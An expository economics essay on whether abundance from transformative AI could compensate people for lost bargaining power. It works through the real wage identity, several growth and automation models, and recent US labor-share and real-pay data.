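# Can Cheaper Goods Make Up for Lost Bargaining Power Under Transformative AI?

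## What would it mean for abundance to make up for lost bargaining power?

Transformative AI is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work and that changes the economy at least as much as industrialization did. It would make many goods far cheaper to produce. It would also make human labor far less necessary, and most people today have their income, and much of their influence, because employers and governments need their work. People disagree about whether cheap goods could make up for losing that influence, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "make up for".

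Several leaders of AI companies promise plenty for everyone. Elon Musk told The Economist that AI and robots will produce so much by 2036 that money will stop mattering, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Musk also expects a "universal high income", though Fortune (2025) found no details from him on how it would work. According to a commentary in Arab News, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "radical abundance" with fairly distributed gains, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants access to powerful AI systems to be almost an entitlement. The investor Vinod Khosla accepted Musk's forecast but added that money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

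The warnings start with that amendment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year may be possible. But he worries that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working once that need goes. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about economies, states and cultures generally. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also without trying to, because the systems run on human labor and thought. They argue that the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence."

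AI has not yet advanced far enough to prove either side right. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by 2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, four years after they could barely produce a coherent line. Yet *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), finds the labor market effects in macroeconomic data "relatively muted" so far. That is consistent with a future of modest change and with the first stage of an extreme one.

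### The terms

*The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, collects several definitions of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky defines it by outcome alone, as a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger, in much less time. Khosla defines it by capability, as AI that does 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The three economists object to Khosla's definition because the list of human tasks changes as machines take them over. People have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what workers did in 1800, and found other work. Both outcome and capability matter for the question of compensation, because the large economic change supplies the cheap goods and AI's ability to do nearly all work threatens people's bargaining position.

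**Labor share** is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land. In *Estimating the US labor share*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics adds the compensation workers earn in a period to an estimate for the labor of the self-employed, then divides the total by the value of output in that period. The bureau acknowledges that the measure does not capture inequality between workers, because a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as labor income.

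**Real wage** is what a wage can buy, meaning the money wage divided by the price of the goods workers consume.

**Bargaining power** is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something by refusing. It depends on each side's **outside option**, which is what that side gets if they don't reach an agreement. A nurse asking for a raise is in a strong position if another hospital is hiring and her own hospital cannot cover her shifts. If a machine can cover them for a small fee, her leaving costs the hospital only that fee, however good she is at the job.

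**Institutional leverage** is the same idea on a larger scale. It is people's ability to make firms and governments take account of their interests. Strikes, votes, tax payments and spending choices can contribute to it.

A **positional good** is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A place at a city's most selective school is an example, since the city can build more schools but cannot give every child a place at the top one.

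### The real wage identity

Three quantities determine what the average wage can buy:

real wage = labor share × output per worker × (price of output ÷ price of consumption goods)

To see why, we can multiply the quantity of goods and services the economy produces per worker by the price of output, which gives the money value of output per worker. Multiplying that value by the labor share, the part that goes to the worker, gives the money wage. Dividing the money wage by the price of consumption goods gives its purchasing power.

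Output per worker counts everything the economy makes, including what machines make with little human help, so it can rise sharply while workers contribute very little. The price ratio exists because households do not buy the same mix of things that businesses produce. Fleck, Glaser and Sprague (2011), in *The compensation-productivity gap*, give computers as an example. Since the 1990s computers have made up a larger part of US business output than of household purchases, so their falling price held down the price of output more than the cost of living. Workers' pay therefore bought less than productivity growth alone would suggest. AI could have the same effect if it lowers the prices of servers and software much more than the price of groceries. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, expects that the relative prices of computers and robots may fall while those of energy,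 food and housing may rise, and land is the clearest example of a good that more machines cannot produce.

As Fleck and colleagues say of their own version, the relationship is "definitional rather than causal". It holds whatever happens, so it cannot predict whether AI will raise wages or explain why the labor share moves. It is useful for catching incomplete arguments, such as the claim that wages must rise because productivity is rising, or that workers must get poorer because their share is falling.

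Now suppose that output per worker rises 20-fold. That is roughly how much living standards in advanced economies have grown since the Industrial Revolution, by Korinek's account. Suppose also that the labor share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent and that relative prices do not change. The wage then doubles, because 20 × 0.1 = 2. Starting from an output of $100,000 per worker, and keeping today's prices throughout, the figures are:

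| Per worker | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | 20 times |
| Wage | $60,000 | $120,000 | 2 times |
| Income of owners of capital and land | $40,000 | $1,880,000 | 47 times |
| Labor share | 60% | 6% | one tenth |

The same result could also come with a lower money wage. If total spending in dollars stayed the same while output rose 20-fold, prices would fall to a twentieth of their old level. The money wage would fall from $60,000 to $6,000, but $6,000 would buy what $120,000 buys now. This is the deflation that Musk predicts, and for a worker with no debts it is equivalent to a doubled wage at stable prices.

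Even with output up 20-fold, the entire gain from this doubling would disappear if the labor share fell to 3 percent, or if the price of what households consume doubled relative to the price of output.

A labor share of 6 percent is far below anything in current short-run projections. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share falls from 60 percent to 45. A figure as low as 6 percent is less strange in the long run. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarizes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labor's share approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. The example is also more favorable to workers than some simulations. Korinek describes scenarios, developed with Donghyun Suh, in which output grows more than tenfold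 and wages collapse. If wages collapsed, there would be no gain in purchasing power to weigh against the loss of bargaining power, and the question would be much easier to answer.

The example also assumes that workers own no capital and receive no transfers, in order to isolate what work alone still provides. But if workers' pension funds held just 1 percent of the owners' claims, they would bring in $18,800 a year per worker. A 10 percent tax on the owners' income, shared equally, would bring in $188,000 per worker, more than the wage. The wage could therefore become a minor part of what people live on, and their living standard would then depend mostly on who owns the machines and what those owners must pay by law. The example further assumes that the number of workers stays the same, and its doubled wage is an average, which could conceal large losses for many people.

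### Three tests of compensation

*Can people buy more?* In the example, they can buy twice as much as before AI. The answer depends on that baseline. Had the labor share stayed at 60 percent, the wage would have been $1,200,000, so a worker could fairly say either that her pay had doubled or that she had lost nine tenths of what she would have earned. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses the pre-AI baseline because the hopeful story is that people will be better off than before, but concedes that some outcomes would look different under a standard of fair division.

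*Are people more satisfied, given where they rank?* The worker's wage used to equal 60 percent of output per worker and now equals 6 percent. If her satisfaction depends only on what she consumes, this decline doesn't matter and she has gained. If it depends on how she compares with others, the result depends heavily on who those others are. If every wage doubles, her rank is unchanged among colleagues and neighbors who live on wages. But she has fallen far behind people who live on capital, and when she and they want the same positional good, she is bidding against people whose income has grown 47-fold. Making everyone richer cannot solve this, because a person can rise in rank only if someone else falls.

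*Can people defend what they have?* A household may be rich this year and unable to stop someone from making it poor the next. Mohseni's model, in which humans and AI systems bargain over a fixed stock of resources, shows that abundance does not guarantee security. If AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, people need only a twentieth of them to live as well as they did before AI, but they may be unable to obtain even that share. A bargain guarantees each side only its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal, and a stronger party may be able to push the weaker one's outside option below what it had before the two met. Both sides can then accept a peaceful agreement that leaves the weaker side worse off than it was before they met. The model treats AI as a party with goals of its own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever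 controls it, so the argument also applies to workers and owners.

The running example gives a rough sense of how much leverage workers lose. In a competitive market, where firms pay workers about what their work adds, a walkout by 1 percent of the workforce would cut output by about 0.6 percent before the change and 0.06 percent after it. A walkout by everyone could cut output far more if some essential tasks still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment: people keep their wealth and purchasing power while their influence over the economy shrinks, and visible prosperity may hide the shift. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich in the statistics. Optimists and pessimists disagree largely about whether people could stay in the relative condition indefinitely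 or would tend to slide into the absolute one.

### Potential and actual compensation

"Compensation" can also mean either that the losers are actually compensated or only that they could be, a distinction economists have argued over since the 1930s. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an economic improvement if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. John Hicks proposed a similar criterion the same year. Neither criterion requires the winners to pay anything, and Kaldor considered whether they should to be a political question.

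If the labor share in the running example falls to 1.5 percent instead of 6, the wage drops from $60,000 to $30,000 and the owners' income per worker reaches $1,970,000. The owners could restore the old wage by handing over about 1.5 percent of their income, so the change easily passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But if they hand over nothing, workers live on half of what they had. Claims that AI will create enough wealth for everyone are usually about the size of the gain, and they can be correct even if most people get poorer.

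Cash compensates for some losses better than others. It can replace lost purchasing power dollar for dollar, but it cannot raise everyone's rank. Lost bargaining power is difficult to compensate for because the payments would have to continue year after year, and the people who depend on them would have given up one of their main ways of insisting on them. We can infer little about whether the payments would last from the size of the gain.

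Compensating workers is harder across borders. Korinek, drawing on work with Joseph Stiglitz, writes that domestic policy can "potentially compensate losers within countries" but that no effective mechanism exists for compensation across borders when new technology worsens a country's terms of trade (the prices of what it sells relative to what it buys). Workers in a country that owns little of the AI industry would be asking for money from a foreign government they cannot vote out.

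## Can wages buy more while labor's share of income falls?

The running example assumes that wages double while labor's share of income collapses. Whether this would happen in a real economy depends on who gets the savings from better machines. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) gives the most general argument that workers, on average, get at least some of them. The argument doesn't depend on which jobs the machines take over, or how many.

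### Why competition can pass the gains to workers

In an economy with one kind of worker and one good, which people can consume or use as machinery, a firm's unit cost, c, is the least it can spend to make one unit of the good. It depends on the wage w, the state of technology θ, and the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, which is the interest rate r plus the rate δ at which machines wear out.

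Competition makes the price equal to unit cost, because a firm that charges more loses its customers and a firm that charges less loses money. If we set the price at 1, then:

c(w, r + δ, θ) = 1

Better technology lowers unit cost c if w and r don't change. Firms then make a profit on every unit, so they try to expand. Under constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), expanding doesn't make them less efficient, and if r is unchanged they can get more machines at the same price. But the number of workers is fixed, so firms bid up the wage until unit cost is back to 1.

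The running example fits this logic. A unit of output initially takes 0.6 hours of work at $1 an hour, plus $0.40 of capital. A new technique then needs only 0.03 hours of work but $0.94 of capital.

| Per unit of output | Old technique | New technique, old wage | New technique, new wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hourly wage | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Cost of labor | $0.60 | $0.03 | $0.06 |
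| Cost of capital | $0.40 | $0.94 | $0.94 |
| Unit cost | $1.00 | $0.97 | $1.00 |

If output per hour of work rises 20-fold while labor's share of income falls from 60 percent to 6, the wage doubles. At the old wage, the new technique would lower the cost of a $1 unit by only 3 cents. But labor would also cost only 3 cents per unit, so the wage doubles when workers receive the entire saving.

It takes just as little to undo this. If the yearly cost of capital went up from 10 percent to 10.3, the owners of capital would absorb the 3 cents and the wage would stay at about $1. If firms gained enough market power to charge 3 percent above cost, the result would be the same. Caselli and Manning give the general rule for the interest rate, for a small improvement in technology:

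change in total wages = extra output from the same inputs − capital stock × change in the interest rate

When capital is a much larger part of the economy than labor, a slight rise in the interest rate can reduce wages by more than a real gain in productivity raises them.

The new technique also needs 47 times as much capital per worker as the old one. Saving for and building those machines takes time, and the interest rate may change in the meantime. Caselli and Manning leave out this period because they compare only economies that have fully adjusted.

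### Several goods and several kinds of worker

With many goods and many kinds of worker, Caselli and Manning prove three separate results, and only the first is about the average.

New technology raises the average real wage if investment goods, such as machines, buildings and software, do not become more expensive relative to consumption goods. When machines get relatively cheaper, existing machines earn their owners less, so the gain has to go to labor. Most data show that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. Pay can rise and still lag behind productivity, so this is consistent with the point by Fleck and colleagues that cheap computers make pay lag. Only an unusual kind of technology would lower the average wage. In Caselli and Manning's example, the technology makes machines much more useful for producing consumption goods but no easier to build. Machines become more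 expensive, and their owners can gain more than the technology adds.

Even then, at least one type of worker must gain from new technology, though that group might be small. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose, and that some might find no demand for their work at any wage.

Every group gains if workers can move freely between occupations. Differences in pay would then reflect only how long the training takes and how unpleasant the work is, so all wages would rise or fall together. Caselli and Manning defend free movement as a description of the long run, because occupations have grown and shrunk enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. The assumption seems right for people choosing a career at 20, but it's much less convincing for a 50-year-old translator.

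All three results assume constant returns, an unchanged interest rate, and that the technology does not weaken competition. (Rising mark-ups are a problem, though constant ones need not be.) They also assume that labor is the only input the economy cannot produce more of. If robots need a rare mineral, or if land runs short, the owners of that mineral or land can take the gain. Finally, the results assume that firms pay workers what their work adds, which may not be true where workers and firms bargain over pay.

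Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, ask how far labor's share can fall before the average wage falls too. Automation lowers the share but can raise output per worker, so the average wage is highest at some particular share. Autor and Kausik prove that, under competition and constant returns, this wage-maximizing share depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labor's share is above that level, more automation raises the average wage even as it lowers the share.

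Autor and Kausik estimate that labor's share is above this level in all twelve rich countries they examine. They also estimate that in the United States, a 1 percent fall in labor's share (from 60 percent to 59.4, say) would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates are less reliable than the theorem because the formula behind them contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit of measurement. Counting the same capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would lower the logarithm by about 7 and turn the estimated gain into a loss. The estimates are therefore poor evidence on whether a share as low as 6 percent would be good for wages. Autor and Kausik also expect wages to fall with labor's share if firms' market power is what pushes it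 down.

### When machines can do every task

Caselli and Manning's argument depends on labor being scarce, and they acknowledge that it fails if robots become identical to people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how an economy might approach that point. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can.

They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below some threshold, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are gross complements. Two things are **gross complements** if making one cheaper or more plentiful raises demand for the other, and **gross substitutes** if it lowers that demand. Loading trucks and driving them are complements, because faster loading creates more work for drivers.

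When machines take over a task, the economy can produce more, which raises wages by increasing demand for the tasks that only people can do. But the displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which pushes wages down. With a fixed stock of capital, wages rise at first and fall later, as the second effect becomes stronger than the first. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages climb until machines can do about four fifths of all tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. By the end, so few human-only tasks remain that some people have to do work machines can also do, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital.

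Building more capital helps workers because, when machines are plentiful, the tasks that still need humans limit production. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh show that if investment could keep up instantly, so that the return on capital never rose, wages would rise with every advance in automation except the last one. Caselli and Manning reach the same conclusion with a different model.

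The effect on wages depends on how quickly the tasks that only people can do disappear. With the parameter values from their simulations, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as the fraction of these tasks shrinks by no more than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up with automation, and wages drop to what a unit of capital earns.

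If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. When automation takes 5 years, wages collapse after about 3. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks to people. Wages collapse in that case too, but start growing again around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labor scarce.

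After full automation, the wage equals what it would be if machines could do no work. That is well below the present wage, because workers already benefit from machines doing part of the work. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is about 1.4 units of output before full automation and 0.5 after it, a loss of almost two thirds. Meanwhile, output growth settles at 18 percent a year.

Caselli and Manning's result differs from this because it assumes that the economy always needs people for something and that the interest rate stays the same. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, savers require a return of 4 percent plus twice the rate of growth, or 8 percent a year when the economy grows by 2 percent and 40 percent when it grows by 18. Caselli and Manning are aware that interest rates depend on growth, but the economies they compare are not growing, so they see no clear reason for the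 rate to rise. If AI brings the growth of 10 to 20 percent a year that Amodei thinks possible, that growth would be a reason for a higher rate for as long as it lasted.

Wages may recover after the collapse, since AI could also automate research. Korinek and Suh find that general productivity then rises quickly and lifts wages along with everything else, even after labor is no longer scarce. With the starting values above, productivity would have to become 2.8 times as high to restore the old wage, and 5.6 times as high to double it. Scarce minerals or energy push wages down. In their model, a single fixed input of this kind eventually brings wages down to the return on capital, even if some tasks can always be done only by people. They expect both forces to matter but do not model them together.

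A government could also protect wages by limiting automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, doing this from year 14 onward can keep wages growing exponentially, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. If the owners of capital had to share even a small part of that output, workers would gain more than they do from the higher wage.

These results assume identical workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can perform, automation reaches them one after another, and each worker's wage then falls to the return on capital. If the most complex tasks are never automated, the shrinking group of workers who can perform them earns more and more, while nearly everyone else's wage equals the return on capital.

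### How long a recovery can take

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) works out the adjustment that Caselli and Manning skip. In the model, robots replace workers, while traditional capital, such as buildings, becomes more useful when there are more workers or robots to use it. Owners of capital save and invest, while workers spend everything they earn.

When robots improve, wages fall at first if robots and people are gross substitutes. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. With Berg and colleagues' main parameter values, wages fall at first if the elasticity between robots and people is above about 1.4. Berg and colleagues knew of no direct estimates of this elasticity, but calibrations to past data on information technology give values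 from about 2.1 to 3.3. They think newer technology could replace people more easily.

Low wages and better robots make investment very profitable. Owners keep adding robots and traditional capital until the return falls back to normal. At that point the price must again equal unit cost, and because robots are cheaper to use than before, the wage must be higher than it was at the start. Berg and colleagues therefore agree with Caselli and Manning about the long run, but workers wait a long time for the higher wage.

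In a fairly optimistic simulation, robots become three times as productive and the elasticity is 2.5. For the first few years, owners shift money out of traditional capital and into robots, which hurts workers twice. The wage takes 20 years to return to its starting level. It ends up 24 percent higher, while output rises 71 percent and labor's share falls from 61 percent to 44. If we add up the whole path, giving less weight to later years as economists usually do, workers lose the equivalent of about 1 percent of their initial consumption, while owners gain the equivalent of almost 24 percent of theirs.

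In the version where robots can do only some tasks, wages still stay below their starting point for 27 years, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs. With an elasticity of 5, recovery takes 38 years, and wages fall by about a fifth at their lowest point. Some combinations of parameters shorten recovery to 12 or 13 years, while others lengthen it to more than 50. With an elasticity of 10, even a modest improvement in robots keeps wages below their starting point for 142 years.

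If robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall and never recover. In one such simulation, they end up 13 percent lower, while capital owners' income grows without limit. This matches Korinek and Suh's result for full automation, and in both cases the cause is that more capital no longer makes labor scarce.

Berg and colleagues also consider robots that replace only low-skilled workers. In these simulations, the low-skilled wage falls by 26 to 56 percent, and the skilled wage rises by 56 to 157 percent in the long run. The average wage still rises, as Caselli and Manning's theorem requires, but it isn't representative of the change in either group's wage.

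### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run of an economy with AGI and is more hopeful about the level of wages, though not about labor's share. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough compute (computing power, plus the energy needed for physical work) and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. **Bottleneck work** has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. His examples include food and energy production, logistics and science. **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth, and he suggests that hospitality, crafts and academic economics might be examples.

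AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work because compute keeps growing while the number of people is limited. If only people did some bottleneck task, the economy would have ever more of everything else and the same amount of that task, so it would become worthwhile to use compute there too. This does not violate comparative advantage, the principle that even a less productive country gains by specializing in what it does relatively best, but it does mean that people cannot keep any essential task entirely to themselves. Supplementary work does not cause this problem, and some of it may stay entirely human.

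From then on, people and compute simply add to each other. If all work is bottleneck work, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the compute needed to reproduce her work. If replacing an hour of a surveyor's time would use compute that could otherwise produce $60 of goods, she earns $60 an hour. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise firms would replace them.

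Labor's share is then H ÷ (Q + H). Because H is limited and Q is not, the share tends to zero. It reaches 6 percent when the economy has about 16 times as much compute as it would take to reproduce all human work, and 0.6 percent at about 166 times. The wage is the same in both cases. So in Restrepo's economy, labor's share would keep falling below the 6 percent of the running example, and output would keep growing while the wage did not.

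Restrepo argues that wages tied to the cost of compute have a floor, even though computers have quickly become cheaper. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. Under constant returns, they would produce as much per person as before AGI. In an efficient market, moving them there cannot raise total output, so their work outside the zone must already be worth at least that much. Total wages therefore cannot fall below their level before AGI. On this basis, Restrepo concludes that average wages are higher in an economy with AGI.

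The guarantee holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete for them with the AGI economy, and Restrepo says "the logic breaks down". He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI could help expand the supply of those inputs too. His formal result also assumes that the economy before AGI has no compute, while today's economy is full of computers, so the guaranteed floor may be below today's wages. Korinek and Suh's simulated workers lose almost two thirds of their wage and still earn what they would have earned with no automation, so their collapse is compatible with Restrepo's floor.

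Whether wages can fall during the transition depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is the constraint, total wages rise throughout, although workers with a particular skill earn less for a while when AI takes over some of their tasks. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, automation comes in jumps, and total wages can drop. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium because they are scarce, but they lose it all at once when AI becomes able to do the last of those tasks.

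Restrepo then extends the model so that AI also does science. Technology now improves as compute grows, and his equations imply that wages grow with it forever, but that output grows faster and labor's share still tends to zero. The extension still assumes that only compute and skill are scarce.

### Who gains and who loses behind the average

In most of these models, capital takes a growing share of income. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, leave capital out and still find that some workers become poorer. In their model, people build the AI, and when AI companies compete with each other, wages add up to all of output, so labor's share stays at 100 percent.

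One model divides workers into three groups. AI can replace the first, such as customer service workers and routine coders. The second, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. The third, such as doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Replaceable workers can earn no more than the price of the AI that does the same work, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper to produce. Wages for workers who can build AI grow faster than output, because AI companies and other firms both want to hire them. The third group's wages grow in line with output.

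Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three groups of equal size. If only the second group can build AI, their equations give the following changes when AI becomes six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it:

| | Change in real wage |
|---|---|
| Replaceable workers | −64% |
| AI builders | +117% |
| Other workers | +27% |
| Average | +27% |

The average wage would rise 27 percent and labor's share of income would not fall, so neither measure would show that a third of workers had lost most of their pay.

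Replaceable workers who retrain as AI builders earn the higher wage, but the gap between the two wages doesn't narrow during the transition, because having more builders also makes AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the replaceable workers who remain. A monopolist that sells AI at a high price slows its adoption, so replaceable workers lose less than they would under competition, though output and AI builders' pay are lower. Caselli and Manning, by contrast, worry that rising mark-ups could lower wages.

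The replaceable workers' wage eventually recovers only if they can help build AI, for example by training and checking AI systems. Once all of them have moved into that work, their wage starts to rise in line with output, though it remains a smaller fraction of output than before. If AI companies have no use for them, their wage keeps falling as long as AI improves.

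## What do the data on labor's share and real pay show?

A mild version of the running example has already happened in the United States. Average pay buys more than it did a generation ago, although workers receive a smaller share of income. That result depends a lot on which workers, prices and years we count.

### The newest US figures

Workers in nonfarm businesses received 53.0 percent of the value of those businesses' output in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026), and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent.

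News reports often give a lower figure for the second quarter, 52.8 percent, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026). That release predates the annual revision of the national accounts, which raised both output and pay. The bureau's current indexes imply a second-quarter share of about 53.4 percent. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) still used 52.8 a week after the new release. The difference is small compared with the fall since 2000, but it is large enough to make single quarters unreliable.

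The Commerce Department's figure is lower again. Employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The two agencies measure different things:

| | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Commerce Department |
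|---|---|---|
| Whose pay | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Employees only |
| Part of the economy | Nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP | All of it |
| Government and nonprofits | No | Yes |
| Owner-occupied homes | No | Yes |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |

The Commerce figure is lower because it leaves out the self-employed and counts owner-occupied homes. National accountants treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and almost none of that imputed rent is pay. Including government raises the figure, but not by enough to offset the other two effects. It does so because accountants value most government output at cost, which is largely wages. The two figures cover different things, so they don't contradict each other, and the gap between the bureau's 63.9 and Commerce's 49.6 doesn't show a fall in labor's share.

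### Did pay buy more as the share fell?

On average, it did. From 2017 to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation in nonfarm business rose 10.8 percent, while output per hour rose 21.9 percent. The real wage identity (labor share × output per worker × relative prices) accounts for the difference if we use hours instead of workers:

| | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour | +21.9% |
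| Labor share (from about 56.5% to 53.0%) | −6.3% |
| Price of output ÷ consumer prices | −3.1% |
| Real hourly compensation | +10.8% |

About two thirds of the gap between pay and productivity comes from the falling labor share, and the rest comes from consumer prices rising faster than the prices of what businesses produce. Real pay still rose, but by less than the 18 percent it would have risen with the same productivity and prices if the labor share had stayed at its 2017 level.

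If we adjust pay for output prices instead of consumer prices, the increase is 14.3 percent. Consumer prices are appropriate for measuring what a household can buy, but output prices are better for measuring how businesses divide what they earn. Using output prices does not always give a larger increase. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output prices rose 4.1 percent and consumer prices about 3.5 percent, so hourly pay rose 1.0 percent adjusted for consumer prices and less than half a percent adjusted for output prices.

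Revisions can even change whether real pay appears to have risen or fallen. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, describing real pay in the second quarter as "flat to slight contraction". The bureau's figures at the time showed a fall of 0.1 percent over the year, but they now show a rise of 1.1 percent.

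The data are much clearer over the whole postwar period. The bureau puts productivity growth since 1947 at 2.2 percent a year, or more than fivefold in total. Even if labor's share had started at its 1960 peak, it would have fallen by only a fifth. Average hourly compensation, measured in what businesses produce, must therefore have risen at least 4.5-fold. Productivity growth far outweighed the fall in labor's share, but that fall was much smaller than the 90 percent drop in the running example.

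These figures are all averages. In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay*, Bivens and Mishel (2015) track the median worker, who is in the middle of the pay distribution. Between 1973 and 2014, productivity net of depreciation grew by 1.33 percent a year, or about 72 percent in total, while median hourly compensation grew by 0.20 percent a year, or about 9 percent in total. Bivens and Mishel attribute more than two thirds of the gap to inequality, which includes both growing pay differences between high and low earners and the shift of income from labor to capital. Most of the remainder comes from the same difference between consumer and output prices.

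It is hard to call a 9 percent rise over four decades compensation for lost bargaining power. But low earners' pay can catch up even while labor's share is low. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Dube and McGrew found that rapid wage growth in low-paid jobs after the pandemic reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the pay gap between high and low earners. Neither the average wage nor labor's share would have shown this.

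### Is the decline real?

Some economists think that much of the fall in labor's share comes from how statisticians record income.

**Self-employment.** A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, and nobody observes the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector. If she works 2,000 hours and employees earn $40 an hour, the bureau counts $80,000 as labor income. If her business makes $100,000, the other $20,000 counts as capital income, even if she makes more only because she is good at her job and charges accordingly. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, estimated that this method produced about a third of the decline in labor's share that the bureau had published for the previous 25 years.

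Depreciation can lower labor's share of gross output even when owners don't take a larger share of net income, because some output only replaces worn-out equipment and isn't income for anyone. Suppose output is 100, depreciation is 10 and workers receive 60, which is two thirds of the remaining 90. If depreciation rises to 19 and workers still receive two thirds of net income, they get 54, and their share of gross output falls by 6 percentage points. AI could increase this effect because servers become obsolete quickly. US net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in summer 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures Roytburg cites. If the country kept buying at that pace just to replace old machines, their depreciation would equal about 1.4 percent of GDP.

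*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) subtracted depreciation and separated housing from the rest of the economy in several rich countries. Capital's net share of income had risen since 1948, but the entire long-run increase came from housing. Outside housing, capital's share had fallen until the 1970s and then roughly recovered. In these figures, a homeowner earns more from capital when her house would rent for more, though she may have no more influence over her employer.

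**Intangible assets.** National accountants used to treat software and research as ordinary business expenses, but now treat them as investment. If a firm has output of $100 and a payroll of $60, and its programmers write $10 worth of software for its own use, counting the software as investment raises output to $110. The payroll is still $60, so labor's share falls from 60 percent to about 55. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this accounting change explains the entire long-run decline in the US labor share. The result depends on assigning all the extra income to capital, as the accounts do. But the firm does own the software and keeps it if the programmers leave, which matters more for bargaining power than when accountants began to record it.

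The bureau's data on nonfinancial corporations help test whether these problems also explain the recent decline. This sector produces about half of GDP and contains neither self-employed people nor owner-occupied homes. From 2017 to the second quarter of 2026, labor costs per unit of output rose 23.7 percent and prices rose 32.9 percent, so labor's share fell by about 7 percent of its starting value. That is slightly more than in nonfarm business as a whole. Depreciation, interest and business taxes together rose 24.3 percent per unit, also less than prices. Profits per unit rose 93.7 percent.

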